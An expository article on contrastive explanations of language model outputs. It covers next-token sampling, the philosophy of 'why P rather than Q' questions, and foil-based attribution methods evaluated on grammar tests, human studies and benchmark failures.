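# Contrastive explanation of model outputs: why a language model gave this answer rather than another

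## How a language model arrives at an answer, and what "why this one?" can mean

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?". Philosophers and social scientists developed the idea to explain everyday events and human actions, and AI researchers later used it to explain the decisions of machine-learning systems. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) extended it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For a language model, the question is why it continued a given text one way rather than another.

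A person types "Tell me a spooky joke", and the model answers, "Why did the chicken go to the séance? To get to the other side." The person may wonder why the model told that joke. It could have told many others, and may well tell one of them in reply to the same request next time. What could count as an explanation depends a good deal on how the model produced the text, so we describe that process first.

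### From text to probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives 50 to 200 thousand as the typical size. Every token of an answer comes out of the same loop:

1. A neural network takes in the whole text so far, meaning the request plus whatever part of the answer already exists. It represents each token as a list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer, mixing in information from earlier tokens. Current models have from a dozen to more than a hundred layers. The intermediate numbers are the network's internal activations.
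2. From the activations at the last position, a final layer computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits.
3. A function by the name of softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The result is the next-token distribution.
4. The sampler, a short piece of ordinary code, picks one token from that distribution.
5. The new token joins the end of the text, and the loop starts over. It stops when the sampler picks a special end-of-text token or when the answer reaches a length limit.

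Step 3 is the one that needs a formula. Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number chosen in advance. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding 5 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, because only the gaps between logits matter.

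Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, works through a toy case. The text so far is "The dog chased", the vocabulary has just three tokens ("cat", "ball" and "car"), and their logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21 before rounding, so "cat" gets 7.39/11.21, or about 0.66. The same arithmetic at three temperatures gives:

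| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

At a temperature of 1, the distribution is the one the network learned to produce in training. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits and makes the most likely token even more likely, while a higher one narrows the gaps and flattens the distribution. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, but raising it can take "car" from about one run in fifty to about one in five without any change in the network.

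Temperature matters for whole conversations too. Kong and Lin ran 245 simulated social interactions at four fixed temperatures and found that 16 to 17% of individual outcomes flipped between the middle settings, where an outcome is success or failure at one goal of the conversation. Some of those flips may be due to chance, since a rerun at the same temperature can also flip an outcome. The person asking for a joke usually leaves the temperature alone, and sometimes can't change it. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on its model Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error.

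### The draw

By design, chance plays no part until step 4. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) compares the main families of generative models by where the randomness enters. A generative adversarial network, a type of model best known for images, starts from a list of random numbers and transforms it into an output, so the randomness passes through the whole network. A language model's network computes a distribution, and the random draw from that distribution happens afterwards, outside the network.

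Everything the network contributes to the choice of a single token is in the probabilities, which makes that choice easier to explain. Over a longer answer, the network's contribution is harder to separate from the draw, because each drawn token becomes input and all later computation depends on it.

Sources differ slightly on where the network's computation ends and sampling begins. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the conversion into probabilities as part of sampling, which would make the logits the network's final output. The difference matters little, because softmax is fixed arithmetic and the logits and temperature together determine the probabilities.

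*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) describes the sampler as a function with two inputs, the next-token distribution and a random number $r$ between 0 and 1. Together, these inputs determine the token. A simple way to build such a function is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. In the dog example at temperature 1, "cat" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.66, "ball" covers 0.66 to 0.90, and "car" covers the rest. An $r$ of 0.31 therefore selects "cat", and an $r$ of 0.70 selects "ball".

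The random number normally comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting value called the seed. Some services let the user choose the seed. In its documentation, Cohere, a company that sells access to language models, shows two requests to "say a random word" with the seed 45, and both return "onomatopoeia". Cohere also warns that model updates may invalidate a seed.

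The draw happens outside the network, so a company can change it without changing the network. Anthropic does this to watermark Claude's text. According to Raschka, a writer on machine learning, a secret key and the most recent tokens seed the pseudorandom choice, which then favours some candidates over others and leaves a detectable statistical pattern over many tokens. Anthropic says the method has no practical impact on the quality or content of the outputs. Still, a particular word in Claude's answer may be there partly because of a key unrelated to the request.

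A sampler can also avoid randomness by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The formula approaches this rule as the temperature goes to 0. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts a "temperature of 0" switches to greedy decoding. Barolo notes that the drawback is dull and repetitive text.

Thinking Machines found that public services often return different answers to the same prompt under greedy decoding, which should give the same answer every time. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A busy server processes more requests together than a quiet one, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions, which shifts the logits slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that shift can change which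 one is chosen. This variation is an unintended effect of the engineering and is separate from deliberate random sampling.

Tewari also describes two common compromises between greedy decoding and sampling from the full distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed p. Both then rescale the probabilities of the remaining tokens and sample from them. With k set to 2, the sampler can never choose "car" as the thing the dog chases, although the network gave it a probability of 0.10. The answer to "Why not car?" would then depend on the sampler's settings and the ranking of the three tokens, not on chance.

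### Three jokes and four questions

The following example is invented, and far simpler than any real case. Suppose a model can tell only three jokes, and a single token decides which one it tells:

- **A:** Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up everything.
- **B:** Why did the chicken go to the séance? To get to the other side.
- **C:** What do you call a bear with no teeth? A gummy bear.

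The temperature is 1, and the sampler draws from the full distribution. The probabilities depend on the request:

| Request | A (atoms) | B (séance) | C (bear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me a spooky joke" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "Tell me a joke" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The person asked for a spooky joke, and the model told B.

When the answer is one token from one draw, it is clear where the choice happened. In real cases this is harder to tell. A joke runs over many tokens, and the same joke can be worded in many ways. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a model whose thinking is always on and, by default, hidden from the user. In a model like that, the choice of the chicken may have happened hundreds of draws into the hidden reasoning.

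In the question "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact, or what happened, and Q is the foil, an alternative that did not happen. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes these terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton and applies them to the predictions of AI systems. Here the fact is that the model told joke B, and "why that joke?" could mean at least four different questions, depending on the foil.

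**Why B rather than A?** This question is awkward to answer because joke A had a higher probability than joke B, 0.5 to 0.3, and greedy decoding would have produced A. We therefore can't explain the choice of B by saying that it was the most likely joke.

**Why B rather than C?** Here B is more likely than C, by odds of three to two. An explanation can at least point to something that made B more likely, though the margin is small and the model would still give C in one run out of five.

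**Why B here, when A is so much more likely without "spooky"?** Adding "spooky" to the request raises the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers the probability of A by the same amount. The probability of C doesn't change. A is still the most likely joke on both requests, so greedy decoding would have produced A with or without the word.

**Why B on this run and not on the next?** The jokes occupy the same intervals as before: A from 0 to 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.8, and C from 0.8 to 1. On this run $r$ was, say, 0.62, which gave B. On the next it is 0.31, which gives A, the joke about atoms. The request, activations, logits and probabilities are the same on both runs.

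### Two disputes

One dispute is about which alternative the model's answer should be compared with. It may be another answer to the same prompt, so that "spooky" stays in place and the rivals to B are A and C. The explanation then has to identify what made B more likely than the rival, or what supported B even though the rival was more likely. Or the comparison may be with the model's behaviour on the prompt without "spooky", in which case the explanation has to identify what the word changed. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* uses "contrastive" for the choice between two outputs given one input, and "counterfactual" for the search for a change to the input that would make the foil more likely. The probabilities to explain also differ. They are 0.3 for B and 0.5 for A when both come from the same prompt's distribution, but 0.3 with "spooky" and 0.1 without it when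 the comparison is across two prompts and so two distributions. Someone who asks "why that joke?" has not specified which comparison they mean, and may not have noticed that there is a choice.

The other dispute is over what explains the outcome of the draw. The network gave B a probability of 0.3 and would have done the same on a run that ended in A, so nothing in the network distinguishes the two runs before the draw. One view is that the probabilities have an explanation but that, beyond them, this particular joke has none. Another is that a probability of 0.3 is all the explanation such an event needs, even when another joke was more likely. A third is that the 0.62 in the sampler explains the result, because with that number only B could have come out.

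## What a foil does to a why-question

Both disputes are partly about what someone wants to know when they say "rather than". Philosophers of science have argued about that since the 1970s, mostly using examples of crimes, illnesses and races, and their distinctions also apply to the séance joke.

A favourite example is Willie Sutton, an American bank robber. In the story, a priest visits Sutton in prison and asks why he robs banks, and Sutton answers, "Because that's where the money is." The philosopher Alan Garfinkel pointed out that the two men had different alternatives in mind. Sutton's answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, which is what the priest wanted to know.

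Garfinkel, Fred Dretske and Bas van Fraassen all defended contrastivism, the view that every why-question has a foil, whether or not the speaker states it. On this view, "Why did Sutton rob banks?" is incomplete, and people can complete it in many ways. Sober discusses several in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*. Sutton may have robbed a bank rather than a candy store because he wanted as much money as he could get and thought the bank had more. He may have robbed a bank rather than a bar because bar owners keep weapons and are willing to use them. The money doesn't explain why Sutton, rather than Sue, robbed the bank, because it was there for Sue too. Perhaps they belonged to the same gang and tossed a coin for the job, or perhaps Sue was a stranger who had never thought of robbing a bank.

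Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, argues that a foil has to be something a person could reasonably have expected in the circumstances. Not every false statement meets this condition. For example, nobody asks why two and two make four rather than London being in Asia. Khalifa's main example is Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves. Critics objected that if it did, the stars should appear to shift as it travels, an effect called parallax, but they looked fixed. The critics' foil, stars in parallax, was a prediction of the theory they were attacking. Copernicus answered that the stars were much further away than anyone had assumed, so they only appeared fixed.

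### Lipton's Difference Condition

An explanation of why P happened rather than Q may not explain why P happened rather than some other foil. Suppose Johnson wins a race against Christie and Williams, and that Johnson and Williams both took steroids. The steroids may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but they can't explain why he won rather than Williams. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton objects to the simple proposal that we can answer "why P rather than Q?" by explaining P and then pointing out that P ruled out Q, because the same explanation would then serve for every foil that P rules out.

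The philosopher David Lewis made a better proposal, which was to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. In 1979 Lewis went to Monash University in Australia rather than to Oxford, and he explained that Monash had invited him. His wish to see good friends at Monash fails this test, because he also had good friends at Oxford and the same wish would have been a cause of going there. Lipton points out that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice.

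Lipton's own answer is the Difference Condition. Under this condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Monash's invitation explains the choice of Monash over Oxford because Oxford didn't send one. If both had sent invitations, Monash's wouldn't explain the choice.

The standard test case is paresis, which in this literature means a brain disease that can follow untreated syphilis. Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Smith had syphilis and Jones never did, which explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. If Jones had also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis would still be a cause of Smith's paresis, but it would not explain the contrast with Jones. Only a minority of people with late-stage syphilis develop paresis, and nobody without syphilis can, so the original explanation seems to work even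 though Smith was unlikely to develop paresis.

The condition resembles a controlled experiment. Lipton compares it to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which looks for the cause of an effect among the differences between a case where the effect occurs and a similar case where it doesn't. He also admits that the condition is too simple. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that is irrelevant to why he chose Monash over Oxford, so we need a rule for which missing events count as "corresponding". The two sides also usually differ in several ways, and some differences may favor the fact while others favor the foil.

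### One case or two

The fact (Smith has paresis) and the foil (Jones has paresis) are compatible, since Smith and Jones could both have fallen ill. In the race example, the fact and the foil are incompatible because Johnson and Christie could not both have won.

When a foil is incompatible with what happened, the why-question is about one process that could have ended differently. "Why did the model tell the séance joke rather than the one about atoms?" is about a single run, which could produce only one of those jokes. A compatible foil instead comes from a second case that turned out differently. Suppose one person asks for a spooky joke and gets the séance joke, while another asks for any joke and gets the one about atoms. "Why did they get different jokes?" is about two runs, and the foil is compatible because both people could have received the same joke.

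Lipton thinks the two kinds of contrast are closer than they look. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, he says, we often want to know what made the difference between Smith being ill and Smith being well. We can't observe a healthy Smith, so we use Jones as a stand-in. Comparing Smith with Jones also makes the question more definite. "What would have been different earlier if Smith had not fallen ill?" has countless possible answers, but the comparison holds fixed everything that Smith's past shares with Jones's and lets only the rest vary. The choice of stand-in affects which cause we cite. To explain a famine in India, we would cite the drought if we compared this year with other years, when food reserves were just as low, but the lack of reserves if we compared India with other countries that had the same drought.

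Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that "rather than" has two different uses, and that Lipton and others went wrong by treating them as one. On his analysis, the question about Smith and Jones is two questions: why Smith got paresis rather than not getting it, and why Jones did not get it rather than getting it. We answer both with the same generalisation about syphilis, applied once to each man. But when we answer "Why did Jones rather than Smith win first prize in the essay competition?", we apply a generalisation, that the best essay wins, only once, and it explains both who won and who didn't. Gijsbers calls the Smith and Jones type a "contrast of parallels". For the essay type he uses van Fraassen's term "contrast class", meaning the set of alternatives to what happened.

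Tim Miller, a computer scientist who studies explanation in AI, makes a similar distinction using structural causal models, in which equations give the value of each variable from the values of its causes. For Miller, "why P rather than Q?" is about a single situation in which P happened, and the explanation pairs the actual value of some cause with another value that would have led to Q. "Why P but Q?" is about two actual situations, one where P happened and one where Q did, and the explanation cites a cause whose value differed between them. In Miller's wording, we would ask why Smith got paresis but Jones stayed well. Since Q happened in a "but" question, it isn't a foil in the strict sense.

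The distinction can decide whether an explanation succeeds. If the fact is still Smith's illness but the foil changes from Jones falling ill to Smith staying well, syphilis may no longer be the answer. Syphilis made Smith's paresis possible, but most people with syphilis never develop paresis. Sober concludes that syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, but not why Smith got it rather than avoiding it. Gijsbers believes that both explanations are good. The case of the word "spooky" is much the same. The word tripled the probability of the séance joke, so it helps to explain a difference between the two requests, but the joke about atoms was still more likely on both.

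### One process and no second history

The Difference Condition compares two histories, so it is hard to apply to a single process that could have ended in two ways. Lipton concedes that his model works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. For example, the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there was no second thermometer in which the temperature stayed the same. Similarly, a particle swerved rather than moving in a straight line because it passed through a field, but there was no second particle to compare it with.

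Incompatible foils cause trouble when the same factor bears on both outcomes, but they are not always a problem. Lewis could not be at Monash and Oxford at once, yet the condition still gives the right answer, because each university could have sent its own invitation.

Sober builds his objection on cases like that. When a coin heavily biased towards heads lands heads, the bias explains both why it landed heads and why it didn't land tails, without a second history. Likewise, Sutton's desire for cash and his belief about where it was explain both why he robbed the bank and why he left the candy store alone. The two stories about Sue show that the wording of a contrastive question doesn't settle whether one history is enough. If she and Willie tossed a coin for the job, the toss explains both why he did it and why she didn't, but if they were strangers, we need a separate history for each.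 Sober admits that he made the opposite mistake in 1986, when he claimed that such questions always presuppose a common cause.

The coin's bias towards heads and its lack of a bias towards tails are the same fact described in two ways. A defender of the condition could cite the lack of bias as the missing event, but that event seems to have been invented to save the rule. Lipton's own suggestion is more promising, though he leaves it undeveloped. He suggests adding a claim about what would have been different if the foil had happened, for example that if the mercury had fallen, the temperature would have fallen too. Sober instead replaces the condition with an account that requires, among other things, that the cause make P more probable than Q.

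We think the objection succeeds against the Difference Condition as a general rule. It matters for language models because one draw from a model is much like one toss of the coin. In the joke example, a single computation on a single request gives the séance a probability of 0.3 and the bear 0.2. Whatever favoured the séance over the bear must be in that computation. The condition fits much better when we compare two requests, one with "spooky" and one without.

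### Do all why-questions need a foil?

Non-contrastivists hold that explanation of a plain fact is basic, and that we can translate any contrastive question into plain ones. Dennis Temple and John Carroll take "why P rather than Q?" to mean "why P, and why not Q?". David-Hillel Ruben takes it to mean, roughly, "why P, and why did P prevent Q?". Christopher Hitchcock reads it as "why P, given that either P or Q happened?".

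The jokes show one difficulty with the translation into "P and not Q". A run can produce only one joke, so "séance and not atoms" and "séance and not bear" both describe the same outcome as "séance". If we only had to explain the combined fact, the question about the atoms and the question about the bear would be the same. But the séance was less likely than the atoms and more likely than the bear, so an explanation may well answer one question but not the other. Sober raises this objection in general form, and so does Shan in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, a review of the debate. Ruben's translation has trouble with compatible foils, because Smith's illness prevented nothing. Shan finds Hitchcock's translation the most promising but doubts that it is still non-contrastive, since the contrast returns as a background assumption.

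Another argument against the translations is that a contrastive question can be easier to answer than the plain one. Lipton went to see *Jumpers*, a contemporary play, on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he chose *Jumpers* over *Candide*, but it may not explain why he went to *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. Carroll replies that the preference explains both. Gijsbers answers with the example of a man who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more. That man also prefers contemporary plays, but it would be bizarre to say that this is why he spent his evening at one. Gijsbers's answer seems right to us, and it counts against any translation that includes a full explanation of P.

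Contrastivists also have difficulty with why-questions that seem to have no foil. Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick argue that a chemist who asks why a sample of copper burns green may only want to know where the green comes from, not why the flame isn't red. Contrastivists can reply that she is asking why it burned green rather than not green, and Gijsbers accepted this reading in 2011 because it gives a single theory for all why-questions. Michael Strevens objects that an explanation of "P rather than not-P" must also explain why not-P failed to happen, which an explanation of P alone need not do. By 2018 Gijsbers had changed his mind, and Shan quotes him as saying that nothing justifies the "rather than not" reading except the wish to save contrastivism.

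Gijsbers's 2018 account, as Shan reports it, tries to reconcile the two sides by treating a contrastive explanation as part of a larger one. The full explanation of a plain fact would cover every possible foil, and nobody ever gives such an explanation. In practice we give parts of it, and a foil indicates which part we want. The remaining disagreement is then only about words. Shan sees the appeal but doubts that the distinction would still be worth keeping, since no actual explanation would count as plain. He thinks neither side has made its case. Even if we can turn every contrastive explanation into a plain one, we may also be able to do the reverse, and then neither kind is more basic.

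Changing the foil often changes which causes are relevant, and readers can accept this without taking a side here. A contrastivist will say that the drought and the missing food reserves answer two different questions about the famine, while a non-contrastivist can call them two parts of one long answer. Both can cite the missing reserves when asked why India rather than its equally dry neighbours went hungry. Some changes of foil make no difference, however. Sutton's wish for money explains why he passed over a newsstand just as well as why he passed over the candy store.

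The practical value of a foil is clearest when something has gone wrong. Lipton imagines a car that belches thick black smoke and an owner who receives a complete scientific explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes in that explanation also make the car run, so removing one might stop the engine. The owner would do better to ask why the car smokes instead of running as it should, because the answer leaves out the causes that both conditions share and points to the part that needs repair.

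## The view that the alternative is another answer to the same prompt

The simplest foil for a model's answer is something else the model could have written in reply to the same prompt, such as the joke about atoms or the one about the bear. There is a good case for choosing such foils, because we know how close the model came to writing them. The computation that gave the séance joke a probability of 0.3 also gave the joke about atoms 0.5, whereas we can only guess how close Sutton came to robbing the candy store. Anyone with access to the network can compare the two jokes without finding a second case to stand in for the answer the model didn't give. People also tend to want this comparison when an answer is wrong. If a model puts a comma in a text that should have none, its developer will want to know why it wrote a comma rather than "and".

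### The logit difference

Take two candidate tokens, $a$ and $b$, for the same position in the text. Softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum over the vocabulary. If we call that sum $S$, it cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{\exp(z_a/T)\,/\,S}{\exp(z_b/T)\,/\,S} = \exp\left(\frac{z_a - z_b}{T}\right)$$

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

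$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{z_a - z_b}{T}$$

At a temperature of 1, the logit difference equals the logarithm of the odds. A difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of $a$, and a negative difference means that $b$ was more likely.

The odds between two tokens don't depend on the logit of any other token. In the dog example, "cat" and "ball" have logits of 2.0 and 1.0, so the odds of "cat" over "ball" are 2.7 to 1. If the logit of "car" rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the probability of "cat" would fall from 0.66 to 0.42 and that of "ball" from 0.24 to 0.16, but the odds would stay the same.

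The difference between the séance joke and the atoms joke is ln(0.3/0.5), or about −0.51. The atoms joke was more probable, although the model produced the séance joke. The difference between the séance joke and the bear joke is ln(0.3/0.2), or about +0.41.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a formal reason not to explain the logit of the séance joke on its own. If every logit in a network went up by 3 whenever the word "dog" appeared in the prompt, the probabilities would stay the same, but an explanation of the logit of "cat" would attribute 3 extra points to "dog". The 3 cancels in the difference between two logits. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

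Their argument concerns classifiers in general, but the demonstrations come from image recognition. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered image classifier whose output probabilities were unchanged, while heat maps computed from its logits kept highlighting the upper left corner of the picture. Because the classifier was deliberately manipulated, this result doesn't show that single-logit explanations of ordinary models are worthless. Srinivas and Fleuret note that such explanations look surprisingly sensible in ordinary image models.

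### From the difference to the words of the prompt

The logit difference measures how strongly the model favoured one token over another. To find out which words of the prompt were responsible, Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig adapted some existing methods in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. These methods give each prompt token a saliency score, a number for how much it mattered. The gradient version works like this:

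1. Run the model on the prompt and subtract the logit of the foil from the logit of the fact.
2. Compute the gradient of this difference with respect to the list of numbers that represents each prompt token. The gradient measures how fast the difference would change if those numbers changed slightly.
3. Multiply each entry of the gradient by the matching entry in the token's own list, and add up the products. A positive total means that the token favoured the fact, and a negative total means that it favoured the foil.

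The older, non-contrastive version uses only the fact's logit in step 1. A simpler variant replaces step 3 with the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which shows how much a token mattered but not in which direction.

Gradients only approximate the effect of a word. A more direct method, input erasure, blanks out one token at a time, runs the model again and records how much the logit difference changes. We can do this by hand with the joke table if we assume that blanking out "spooky" has the same effect as leaving it out of the request. With the word, the log-odds of the séance over the atoms are −0.51. Without it, they are ln(0.1/0.7), or −1.95. The word therefore scores +1.44, which means it greatly raised the odds of the séance over the atoms, but other influences still made the atoms more likely. With the bear as the foil, the same word scores only +1.10. Erasure uses a second prompt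 only to measure the word's effect, and the foil is still another answer to the first prompt.

Yin and Neubig's main example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, a model from 2019, continued with "barking". The non-contrastive method gives the highest score to "from", the last word of the prompt. This makes sense because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" also end in "-ing", so it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over them. The important word is "dog" when the foil is "crying", since dogs typically bark, and "stop" when the foil is "walking", since people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

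An explanation can also avoid the problem of the single logit without naming a foil, by using the logarithm of the fact's probability. At a temperature of 1, the gradient of that quantity is:

$$\nabla \log p_a = \nabla z_a - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j = \sum_j p_j\,(\nabla z_a - \nabla z_j)$$

The right-hand side is an average of the contrasts between $a$ and every token in the vocabulary, each weighted by that token's probability. For the séance joke, the contrast with the atoms has a weight of 0.5 and the contrast with the bear 0.2. The remaining 0.3 goes to the contrast of the séance with itself, which is zero. So the log-probability does have a foil, which is a blend of everything the model might have written, and the most likely alternatives have the most weight in it.

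The choice between these quantities affects how prompt tokens are ranked. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, scored prompt tokens on 120 factual questions, once for the logit of each generated token and once for its log-probability. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order.

### Tests on grammar and on people

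A saliency score is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which words a model relied on. Yin and Neubig used grammar as a substitute for that knowledge. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" makes "themselves" correct and "herself" wrong, so a good explanation of the choice between them should rank "teenagers" highly. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, on thousands of such pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, covering five grammatical phenomena.

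On average, the contrastive explanations ranked the deciding word higher than the non-contrastive ones, which did not always beat random scores. For pronoun gender in GPT-2, adding a foil to the method in the numbered steps raised its score from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 means that the deciding word always came first. But for pairs such as "that grocery store" and "that grocery stores", where the deciding word usually came right before the choice, the non-contrastive method scored 0.98 and the contrastive one 0.60. A method that tends to rank the last word highest will do well whenever that word is the deciding one. In most of the comparisons, the contrastive version's advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the choice.

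Yin and Neubig also tested whether the explanations helped people predict the model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two candidate words, such as "son" and "brother", and had to say which one GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, which gave 4,000 judgements. The sentences came with one of four kinds of explanation or with none. The model was right on exactly half of them, so students couldn't succeed simply by knowing the correct word.

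| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient, without foil | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient, with foil | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, without foil | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The foil raised accuracy by about one and a half percentage points. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between students and between word pairs, the effect had a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold for significance, so we read this as weak evidence. With erasure, the share of explanations the students called useful rose by 18 points, far more than their accuracy did. The task also suited the method, since a choice between two given words already supplies the foil.

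### Adding up the contributions

In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) divided up the same logit difference in another way. Their method, ALTI-Logit, relies on each layer of a language model adding its output to a running total. A token's final logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in that total, so we can write it as the sum of each layer's contribution.

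Part of each layer's contribution comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text. Ferrando and colleagues split this part into one amount per position. But by the middle of the network, the numbers at each position also include information from other words, so ALTI-Logit estimates what share of each position comes from each original word. In the paper's illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 points to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6 points. Doing the same for the foil and subtracting gives each word's contribution to the logit difference.

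In one example, GPT-2 chose between "has" and "have" after a long subject whose main noun was "report". ALTI-Logit attributed the choice to "report", while the gradient and erasure methods attributed it to other words and disagreed with each other. Across the grammar tests, Ferrando and colleagues found that ALTI-Logit was better than the earlier methods at identifying the word that determines the correct form, and that tracing how the model mixes information from different words helped most when that word was far away. They also found that this word tended to contribute less when the model favoured the ungrammatical option.

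All of these grammar tests assume that a model uses the same clue a grammarian would, but it may not. In "Many people have", a model could rely on "many" and ignore "people", and an accurate explanation would then get a low score. Ferrando and colleagues left out two sets of sentences for this reason. They recommend using the method alongside others as a debugging tool, and warn against treating its output as a definitive explanation.

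### Real failures

The early tests used short sentences and small models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to mistakes that newer models, mainly from the Qwen3 family, made on standard benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, programming and multi-step tool use. It kept the logit difference but replaced the ordinary gradient with a modified one that earlier research had found more faithful to what a model does.

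One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style and forbade commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote a comma where " and" would have obeyed the rule. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, and it clearly did in a model with 4 billion parameters, but not in the smallest one.

On three of the four benchmarks, Tan and colleagues could identify a fault from the word scores in most of the cases they analysed. Usually, the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. They made these judgements by hand, so they may have seen some patterns that weren't there. A firmer result is that masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to stop the model from making its mistake. In mathematics, many errors remained unexplained. For instance, after working out that 1.0175 to the twentieth power is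 about 1.4, the small model preferred 0 to 1 as the next digit, an arithmetic slip that the words of the prompt don't explain.

However, the contrastive form has not become standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) computes its scores from the logit of a single answer, and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability of the whole answer, without a named foil.

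### Where the comparison falls short

Someone has to choose the foil from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) object in *TextGenSHAP* that existing methods, including contrastive ones, don't suit free-form text because they require the candidate outputs in advance. Tan and colleagues accepted a foil only if substituting it for the wrong token corrected the course of the answer, and on two of the benchmarks they found no such foil for about two thirds of the failures.

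The choice of foil is less arbitrary than the size of the vocabulary suggests. When Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 foils by the explanations they produced, similar foils often fell into the same group. With "he" as the fact, for example, "she", "her" and "herself" formed one group. Tan and colleagues tried three other foils for each of 12 failures and found that, on average, 7.5 of the ten most important tokens stayed the same. The explanation changes between foils of different kinds, such as "crying" and "walking" in the dog example.

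Whatever favours both answers equally drops out of the comparison. The word "joke" in the request makes all three jokes likely, so it may get a score near zero when we contrast one with another, even though the model might not have told a joke without it. This helps a developer looking for a fault, as it helped the owner of the smoking car, but it leaves out much of the explanation for someone who wants to know why the model wrote what it did.

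The method also compares single tokens, while people ask about whole answers. So far one token has decided the joke. Suppose instead that the model writes the jokes out word by word, with the same overall probabilities. The jokes about atoms and the séance both begin with "Why", and the one about the bear begins with "What". The first word is then "Why" with a probability of 0.8 and "What" with a probability of 0.2, a logit difference of ln 4, or 1.39. Most of that difference is due to the atoms joke. After "Why", the séance joke has a probability of only 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and adding the logarithm of that number to 1.39 gives log-odds of 0.41 for the séance joke over the bear joke. In general, the log-odds of two answers are a sum over all their tokens. After the first token where the answers differ, the model predicts each answer's tokens from different preceding text, so the softmax sums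 no longer cancel.

The words the model has already written can also distort the scores. Nguyen found that when a method can assign importance to any token in the text, the part of the answer already written receives 29% of it on average and the question only 25%. Someone looking for the important parts of the prompt could easily conclude that the prompt hardly mattered. To explain whole answers, Enouen and colleagues hide different parts of the input, have the model answer each time, and credit each input token with the answers that become more likely when it is present. This method needs no foil chosen in advance, but it requires many more runs.

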